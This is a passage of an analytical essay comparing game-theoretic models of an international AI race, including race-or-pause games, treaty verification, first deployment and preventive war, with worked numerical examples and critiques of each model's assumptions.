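No one can measure μ or e for real AI developers, so the direction in which the percentages move matters more than their exact values. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which can reduce the effect of enmity. Suppose the winner must give away half, and companies regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as one of 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625, and the leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. The original model treats the size of the prize as fixed, but competitors could change it by agreement.

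### When restraint becomes stable

Teams in that model can slow down but never stop. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give two countries a simpler choice between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating by diverting resources from risk reduction. They assume that AGI is "guaranteed to be developed by exactly one country".

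The country that develops the technology first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

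With both countries at the normal pace, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. One that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Restraint is stable if accelerating alone pays less, which means

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.1. The first-mover advantage, A − B, is 8. Acceleration raises a country's chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, for an expected gain of 3.2. Restraint is therefore stable only if the cost exceeds 3.2. Below that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

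But mutual acceleration is stable no matter how large c is, even if c represents human extinction. The model assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Once one country accelerates, both suffer c in full whatever the other does, so the other has no reason to hold back. If the second country added more than 3.2 to the danger in the example, it would do better to keep to the normal pace, and mutual acceleration would no longer be stable. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that further work could change.

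In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. This income matters more when AGI is less likely to arrive in any one round. With the same figures and a cost of 2, restraint is not stable in the single-decision game because the cost is too low. In the repeated game, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint becomes stable once it earns 0.13 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1.2 more. But restraint may well earn less, since AI companies make money from each better model, and then a longer wait for AGI makes restraint harder. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once, but only if it can find out that the other has done so.

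A blog post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, drops the assumption that AGI always arrives. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens, and both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability p of doom, which costs everybody D, and otherwise the builder gains W. A side that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

p > W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when p exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so each hunts the stag if he trusts the other to do so and otherwise settles for a rabbit. As in the RAND model, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because one side holding back does not lower the chance of doom.

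### Four situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause, and the danger depends on which one wins. A state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then safe, whereas a state that wins by racing loses control of its superintelligence 15% of the time. Pausing can therefore reduce the danger even when the rival races. Leonard Dung worked on both this paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so the two are not independent. Two of his co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

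Besides the 15%, the model has four inputs:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the leading state is ahead, taking into account computing power, research and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** falls on both states. It is measured against the value of winning safely, so C = 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
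- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** determines how much luck affects who wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). Depending on the inputs, the states are in one of four situations:

| Situation | Stable outcome | When it arises |
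|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe is so costly that racing isn't worthwhile |
| Preemption | Both race | The states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each will pause if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | One state has a clear lead and the cost is fairly low |

Subversion is the least obvious of these. Take a leader that would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1. If both race, 15% of the leader's victories end in catastrophe, so it wins safely 81% of the time. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, it wins safely 82% of the time. The leader should therefore pause even if catastrophe does it no harm beyond the lost prize. When the leader pauses, the laggard wins 5% of the time if it also pauses and 18% if it races,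 so racing is worth the risk unless C is above about 3.9.

In these formulas, the further behind a laggard is, the higher the cost needed to deter it, because it has less to lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses another model and reaches a different result. In that model, a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable, or if the states are only moderately hostile. Subversion would then be limited to capable laggards in highly hostile rivalries.

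Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is achievable encourages racing. For two equal states, their formulas give the following thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A racer beats a pauser | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 82% of the time | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 68% of the time | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
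| 0.7 | 0.1 | 82% of the time | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

When states are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, extra speed is more likely to bring victory, so only the prospect of a worse catastrophe can deter them from racing. If luck plays a larger part, racing carries the same 15% risk of catastrophe but improves a state's chances of winning by less.

The result concerns how confident a state is that speed will win, which is narrower than the conclusion suggests. One of the two states always wins in this model, even if both pause, so σ cannot represent the possibility that superintelligence is out of reach. Doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable would shrink the expected prize and the expected catastrophe in the same proportion, leaving each state's best choice unchanged unless racing itself is expensive.

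### A simplified game with numbers

The game below simplifies the one by Roussel and colleagues, with two equal rivals that each choose to race or pause. The winner gets a prize of 1 and the loser gets 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a state that races against one that pauses wins 90% of the time. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, in which case both states lose C and neither gets the prize. The 15% comes from Roussel and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

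| A state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **Race** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

For example, a state that races alone wins 90% of the time and keeps control in 85% of those wins, so it gets the prize 76.5% of the time. It wins but loses control 13.5% of the time, which ends in catastrophe.

If its rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of a safe prize from 50% to 76.5%, but also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 13.5%. Pausing is better when 0.135C is more than 0.265, where C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning. Mutual pausing is therefore stable if a catastrophe is at least about twice as bad as winning is good (C above 1.96).

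If the rival races, pausing lowers a state's chance of winning the prize from 42.5% to 10%. It lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Giving up 32.5 percentage points of the chance of winning to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 points makes sense only if C is above 21.7.

Between about 2 and 22, both outcomes are stable, and what a state should do depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If q is that probability, pausing is the better choice when

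q > (0.325 − 0.015C) / (0.06 + 0.12C)

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 1% |

So trust matters over a wide range of C, but the amount required falls quickly as C rises. A state that thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good should pause even if its rival will probably race. If it thinks catastrophe is only three times as bad (C = 3), it needs good evidence that the rival will hold back.

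The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumed 15%. Here is the same game with other risks, leaving everything else unchanged:

| Risk if the winner raced | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 7.9 | C = 75 |
| 15% | C = 2.0 | C = 21.7 |
| 30% | C = 0.5 | C = 8.3 |
| 50% | any cost | C = 3 |

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But respondents answered questions about advanced AI in general, not about how much safer it would be if states paused. Roussel and colleagues set that difference by assuming that a pause removes the risk entirely. In their version of the model, the same number also determines how much faster a racing state is, so nobody can use that version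 to study a race that is dangerous without being fast.

The benefit of pausing is also an assumption. If both states pause, each is assumed to have an even chance of getting a safe superintelligence, worth 0.5 to each, so they give up none of the prize on average. The assumption that the technology will arrive regardless matters most here. If a pause meant that nobody got superintelligence, and a state thought that outcome as bad as losing the race, mutual pausing would be worth 0 and would be stable only above C = 5.7. If the state instead valued the present balance of power at 0.5, the threshold would stay at about 2.

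The assumed distance to the finish can also decide the result. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whoever is doing best. Each step of development earns 4 units, and finishing first earns 10,000. With 100 steps to go, the final prize is worth 100 a step, and developers who ignore safety take over unless ignoring it carries a high risk of disaster for them (above about 78%, if skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast). With a million steps to go, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, and careful developers do better. Two people using this model could therefore make opposite predictions about safety while disagreeing only about how far away advanced AI is.

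### More than two decision-makers

Roussel and colleagues justify having only two players by noting that the chips and researchers are concentrated in very few places. They expect additional states to make a pause harder, and the simplified game supports this. If a racing state keeps its nine-to-one odds against each state that pauses, a mutual pause among three equal states is stable only when C is above 2.95. With ten states, C must be above 4.3. Each state's share of a safe prize shrinks as more states join the game, so each has more to gain by breaking the pause.

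States are also not single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that brings benefits before the next one. Companies have their own plans. A model in which "the United States" races or pauses cannot represent OpenAI's voluntary pauses in 2026 or the export order against only Anthropic. It also cannot represent a government that agrees to a pause but fails to make its companies comply.

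### How much the winner gets

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. It may need a large lead to do that, and large leads are hard to keep. Competitors can learn from a published model's answers, and according to a source they cite, AI companies are far from being able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A country that feared domination could also sabotage or even attack its rival's data centres.

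An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could still give one country a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. That is a good reason not to assume the winner would benefit, but it doesn't show that a large lead is unlikely, and they call their own considerations inconclusive.

The greater dangers of a race reduce the payoff from mutual racing from 2 in the opening table to 1, and the smaller advantage of winning reduces the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3. A state whose rival pauses then gets 3 whether it races or pauses, so racing is no longer always better. These numbers are illustrative, and any small change would break the tie. If racing alone were worth 3.1, for example, the prisoner's dilemma would return.

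In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing more dangerous. A state that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might start a war to prevent it. They also count loss of control and damage to liberal democracy among the dangers, and conclude that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A bigger prize can therefore bring more danger, whereas in the models above the modeller can raise one and leave the other unchanged.

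### What states believe about the danger

Leaders act on the danger they perceive, but Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective number that both states share. Yet they argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly perceive the danger. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes governments set up afterwards.

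This is evidence that governments are concerned, but not that any of them puts C above 2, because a state gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration and could lose the prize by pausing. Governments can also change their minds. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which is on the list, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The difference between states' beliefs matters even more than their average. Suppose one government puts C at 10 and its rival puts it at 1. The rival will race, because at C = 1 racing is the better option whichever choice the first government makes. If the first government understands this, it will race too, even though a 14% chance of its rival pausing would have been enough for it to pause. Persuading one government of the danger may therefore achieve little until its rival is also persuaded and each knows that the other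 is.

A state's beliefs about its rival can also be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and anyone could download many of the leading models. An American decision to race could convince China that it had to do the same, and its response would seem to prove the Americans right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. In the simplified game, racing is the best reply to a rival that is certain to race unless C is above 21.7, so assuming that certainty nearly settles the question.

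### Checking that a rival has paused

In the games above, a state can simply choose to pause. A real government would also have to find out whether its rival had paused, and soon enough to respond. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation would require verification, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of it could prevent a moratorium, but neither group includes verification in its calculations.

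Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does. Two countries agree to pause and pay for inspections, and either may then cheat by continuing in secret. In Gan's illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, a race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race. If d is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay when

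2.5 ≥ d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3.2

which means d of at least 32%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being close to certain to detect it. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government that thought this would be fatal would want far more inspection.

Inspectors have to find cheating before the secret programme overtakes the other country. Gan starts with a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it could learn less from the leader as the gap closed. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. If it started 24 months into the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, and inspectors would have to find cheating about twice as quickly. At some point, inspections cost more than the countries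 gain from the agreement.

With Gan's figures, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement also never starts if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. Even where cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains stable, so the countries still have to trust each other enough to begin. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also finds only that growing risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

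Gan's payoffs are invented, so the 19 months are not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Being overtaken may also matter less than the game implies. Under Gan's figures for technical progress, a follower that cheated from the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader for a time, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI better than the best human scientists. The shrinking time to respond is a more general problem that affects real proposals, such as the AI Futures Project's suggestion that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would be more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example could last.

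The date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. Gan assumes it doubles every six months throughout the pause. If it doubled every three months, the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19. But the two countries would decide how many chips to make, and a treaty that limited chip production as well as training would give them more time to detect cheating.

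## Models in which timing matters, and states that change the pace

Near the end of a race, a state has to decide when to act as well as whether to race. It may have an AI system that it could deploy now at some risk of disaster, or more safely in a year if no rival deploys first. It may also see a rival pulling ahead and wonder whether to attack while it still can. Models of these decisions tend to give more pessimistic results than models in which both states may pause, mainly because their assumptions differ.

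### Deploying before a rival does

The finance researcher David Tan put forward the starkest of these models in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two states that are both close to deploying AGI. The model has five quantities:

- **V** is the value of an AGI that works safely.
- **I** is the cost of deploying it.
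- **π** is the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- **D** is the harm each state suffers if it is unsafe.
- **S** is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. Tan thinks this is close to zero, because the first state to have AGI would dominate the other.

The state that deploys first can expect

(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

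and the other can expect

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A catastrophe would hit both states whoever caused it, so each faces the same expected harm, (1 − π) × D. This harm cancels out when a state compares deploying with coming second. The state therefore prefers to deploy as soon as V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however large D is.

Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 1, and each state loses 20 in a catastrophe. The winner gets V if the AI is safe, and the loser gets nothing. A state then prefers deploying to coming second if V is above 1.25, but expects a net gain from deploying only if V is above (1 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 5, for example, the state that deploys can expect −1 and its rival −4. Each would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both would be better off if neither did.

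A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D is 100, a state still prefers deploying to coming second once V is above 1.25, but it can expect to gain only when V is above 26.25. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect to avoid the war altogether, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

Worry about safety can speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, deploying first is worth an extra D times the difference between the two probabilities. For example, if the state gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, and D is 20, deploying first is worth an extra 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy even an AI with no economic value. Tan finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic,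 xAI and OpenAI. He also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow the race, because it would raise the states' estimates of D without changing what the winner gets.

### How certain the rival is to deploy

Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. find that restraint can be stable if a catastrophe would be bad enough, whereas Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Tan explains that the states in Abraham et al.'s model choose before the race begins. In his own model, the race is already under way and each state assumes its rival will go ahead.

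This assumption is responsible for the cancellation. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both states get 0. If the loser gets nothing, deploying is the better choice when

π × V − I > (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D

D stops affecting the decision only if r is exactly 1. In the example with V at 5, a state should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do so. If D is 100 instead of 20, the rival has to be more than 85% likely to deploy, and if D is 1,000, more than 98.5%. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a state that thinks its rival might wait. Tan's result describes two states well if each is certain that the other will deploy, but it does not show that they had to become certain.

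The assumption that the loser gets almost nothing is also open to doubt. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would run into many of the problems that already make decisive victory rare in major wars, and that being first would bring a smaller military advantage than people expect. But the suicide region would remain even if the loser kept a modest share of the value. With a 20% share, the region in the example would run from about 2.1 to 7.8. Doubt about whether the rival will deploy weakens Tan's conclusion much more than doubt about how much the winner would gain.

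### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to close the region. One is to penalize the state that deploys an unsafe AI but not its rival. If the loser gets nothing, a state then prefers deploying to coming second only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × penalty) / π. Tan sets the penalty at 2D so that the state takes account of the harm to both sides. In the example, this penalty is 40 and raises the threshold from 1.25 to 11.25, the point at which the two states together can expect to gain. A penalty of 20 would raise it to 6.25, enough to prevent deployments that harm even the state that makes them.

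Nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. He concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, but a state that expected to dominate the world might be willing to lose it.

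The other remedy is to share the prize. The loser's share has to be at least

S* = (1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

which is 44% in the example and 49% if D is 100. For any very large catastrophe, the two states would have to split the benefits almost equally. They would also have to trust the winner to hand over half of its gains at a time when nobody could force it to.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) similarly objects that Tan's remedies require an outside authority that can coerce states, and that no such authority exists for the whole world. It proposes a voluntary scheme, funded from the gains of the race, that would pay for faster safety research. The scheme needs no coercion, but states that expect to win the race would have less reason to join.

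Monitoring could help in the early stages. Tan argues that a leader that can see its rival is years from AGI can take the time to make its own system safe. Near the end, monitoring could increase the danger, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Attacking while it is still possible

A laggard with nothing ready to deploy might use force instead. The standard explanation of such attacks comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when war is costly and a negotiated settlement could leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot commit itself to being generous later.

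Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a war takes all of it from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability p now and q later. War costs it c per period, and d is its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Averaged over all periods, its choices are worth the following:

1. If it attacks now, it can expect p − c.
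2. If it waits, the most the rising state can concede is everything in the current period, which has a weight of 1 − d.
3. After that, the rising state offers just enough to prevent a war, which is q − c, with a weight of d.

The declining state therefore attacks if p − c > (1 − d) + d × (q − c), or

p − d × q > (1 − d) × (1 + c)

Fearon writes an equivalent condition in terms of the rising state's chances and the total cost of war. If p is 0.5, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the declining state attacks if q falls below about 0.43, a drop of about seven percentage points.

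The condition holds only while q is at least as large as c, because a state that gives in without fighting can't end up with less than nothing. Allowing for this limit, here is how far the later chance of winning has to fall, starting from 50%, before an attack pays:

| Weight on the future (d) | War costs 0.1 per period | War costs 0.3 | War costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Below 24% | Never pays | Never pays |
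| 0.9 | Below 43% | Below 41% | Never pays |
| 0.99 | Below 49% | Below 49% | Never pays |

When power shifts quickly, the period before the shift is short and d is close to 1. Rapid shifts are therefore more dangerous than slow ones of the same size. But a destructive enough war deters the declining state however much power it is about to lose. When d is 0.9, war must destroy at least 40% of everything at stake to have this effect.

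In this model, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. It would do so even without fearing a later invasion, and neither state misjudges the other's strength or intentions. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. His example is Germany in 1914. He thinks German leaders' fear of growing Russian power made them much more willing to risk a war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

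Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that, in this and several other kinds of conflict, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states would save by not fighting. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and so keeps those savings. If it cares almost as much about the future as about the present, it attacks only when its chance of winning is going to fall by more than w / (1 − w), where w is the share of the benefits that war destroys. That threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the benefits, and 25 points if it destroys 20%. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough. Fearon's thresholds are smaller because his rising state takes all the savings from peace. A rising power could therefore grow a good deal faster without provoking an attack if it found a credible way to leave those savings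 to its rival.

Economic shifts large and fast enough to cause such a war are "exceedingly rare", according to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018). Advanced AI could be an exception, but rapid progress alone would not make it one, because the danger depends on how fast one state pulls away from another. METR's trend measures only how fast the best models improve.

### Preventive war over AI

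AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, describes a world in which one state does pull away. It assumes that AI takes over most AI research and that countries fail to agree on preventing dangerous development. The state with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing and eventually becomes an overwhelming military advantage. Amadori and colleagues think that access to AI capabilities "overwhelmingly determines" geopolitical outcomes in these conditions, and they expect one of three results:

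- One superpower gains permanent dominance over all other states.
- A superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a major war.
- People lose control of the AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

They argue that an attack is more likely if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide its work, because the laggard can then see that it is going to lose and roughly when its last chance to prevent this will come. In Fearon's terms, it knows while p is still substantial that q will be close to zero.

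Whether it would attack depends on the cost. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely cost more than 40% of what they are competing for, so the basic model predicts that neither would start one. But in that model, the worst peaceful result is getting nothing, and a government might think permanent domination by a rival was far worse. Suppose it thinks domination is five times as bad as winning is good, and expects to suffer it if it waits or loses a war. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.9, it would accept a war that cost up to 2.4 per period, six times the previous limit.

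Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over data centres that look harmless. They report that Fearon himself thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

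For an attack to make sense, the speed of progress also has to fall within a certain range. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that if progress is too fast, China may not notice in time to react, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage.

Amadori and colleagues also treat the leader's progress as something the laggard cannot influence. In the model in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014), a state chooses whether to build up its military power, and its rival receives an imperfect signal of that choice. If the rival can see the build-up and would respond with force, the state has a reason not to begin. Visibility could therefore prevent an attack, instead of making one more likely, by deterring the leader from building up. Under secrecy, a rival that cannot check for a build-up might attack on suspicion alone.

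Amadori and colleagues find the future harder to forecast if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research, because no single factor would then determine which state was stronger. For this scenario they only list risks, such as mass manipulation and weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. They find the rapid scenario easier to forecast because they assume that one factor outweighs everything else, including geography, alliances and the quality of governments. This assumption is strong determinism about the effects of AI, and it needs its own evidence.

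### States that direct research

All of these models take at least some features of the technology as given, such as how fast it improves or how quickly people learn to make it safe. But governments pay for research, buy the results, restrict exports and decide what companies may build. If these decisions change when the technology arrives, a modeller cannot explain them by using a fixed arrival date.

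Jade Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2019), models how decisions are made about a "strategic general purpose technology", meaning one with many uses that matters for both the economy and national security. The decision-makers are the state, firms and researchers, each with its own goals, resources and constraints, and the model tracks how their interests align or conflict over the technology's life cycle. Leung tested the model on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and found that it captured much of what happened.

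The encryption dispute of the 1990s shows why the division is useful. The weakened products most people used resulted from a conflict between a government that wanted to restrict strong encryption, firms that wanted to sell it abroad, and programmers who wanted to publish it.

Leung predicted that laws would increasingly constrain AI firms, that governments would press them to serve national security, and that researchers would lose influence. Leung also predicted that the state would exert more control through tools such as export controls. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 fits this prediction well. But control has not grown steadily. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened restrictions on selling advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Leung's three historical cases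 are also all American, so they are a weak guide to how the Chinese state deals with its own firms and researchers.

Some of the earlier results change a great deal if states can direct research. Tan assumes that the chance of an unsafe AI falls exponentially with time, at a fixed rate. Suppose governments doubled that rate by paying for more safety research. By the time the chance would otherwise have fallen to 20%, it would be 0.2², or 4%. In the example with D at 20, the suicide region would shrink from between 1.25 and 6.25 to between about 1.04 and 1.88, even if the two states still distrusted each other. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on safety might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail. Safety research may not speed up in proportion to its budget, but Tan names state investment in it as a natural extension of the model.

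### Forecasts that help to cause a race

A forecast can also change the date it predicts. Suppose AI would take 20 years at ordinary levels of spending, but eight if the leading states launched crash programmes, and each state would launch one only if it expected AI within ten years. Forecasts of 20 years and of eight years would then both come true if everyone believed them, because the first would lead no state to launch a crash programme and the second would lead them all to. A forecast of 12 years, if believed, would be wrong, because no state would launch a programme and AI would take 20 years. Someone who checked the eight-year forecast afterwards would find it correct, and might wrongly conclude that AI would have arrived on that date whatever anyone had forecast.

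The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a weapon built partly because its makers feared they were in a race. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never made a comparable effort. In late 1944 Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made. The United States continued anyway and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Soviet spies had been following the work, and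 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

The fear was reasonable given what people knew in 1939, but it was not the only cause, since a British committee had also concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Physicists in several countries understood nuclear fission by then, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, as weak determinism predicts. But it is hard to see a government spending so much, so quickly, on an untested idea without a war and a feared rival. Although the forecast was wrong about Germany, it helped determine when the bomb arrived and who had it first.

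Something similar could happen with AI. *The Manhattan Trap* reports that advocates of an American project to build superintelligence argue that a race is inevitable and that relying on international cooperation may be naive. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, but might feel compelled to try if Americans insist that a race is on. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that the story of such a race was created and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also reports his view that private American companies have used the story to attract resources and argue for less regulation.

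The evidence about China is limited, because public statements would not reveal a secret programme. Rendall's two co-authors had already made much the same argument in *Against racing to AGI*, so this is not independent support for it.

### When technology can be taken as given

A modeller can reasonably treat technology as fixed when the actors in the model have little effect on it, as is the case for most small states. *The Great AI Game*, by the Austrian institute oiip, argues that countries outside the top tier can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the most advanced models, since freely available models have usually caught up within months. A government deciding how its hospitals should use AI can treat the technology as fixed and still have important choices to make.

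A few smaller countries are exceptions. According to Amadori and colleagues, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding essential parts of the supply chain, though the superpowers would probably replace these within a few years. A model of the next two years would need to include a decision to withhold supplies, while a model of the next 20 might leave it out.

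For most other decisions, treating technology as fixed is more accurate over short periods than long ones. Companies have already ordered the chips and started to build the data centres they will use next year, so a new research programme will have little effect by then. An order to stop, however, can take effect within hours. Over ten years, governments can change how many chips exist, who may buy them and what researchers work on.

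The number of developers matters too. Suppose 20 of them work independently, each is equally likely to succeed in any given year, and the first success takes five years on average. If one developer stops, the average rises to 5 × 20/19 years, a delay of about three months. With only two developers and the same five-year average, losing one would double the average to ten years.

With 20 developers, then, each can treat the arrival date as nearly fixed when deciding its own actions. A treaty or a chip shortage would delay all 20 at once, and the calculation for a single developer can't be used to estimate the length of that delay.
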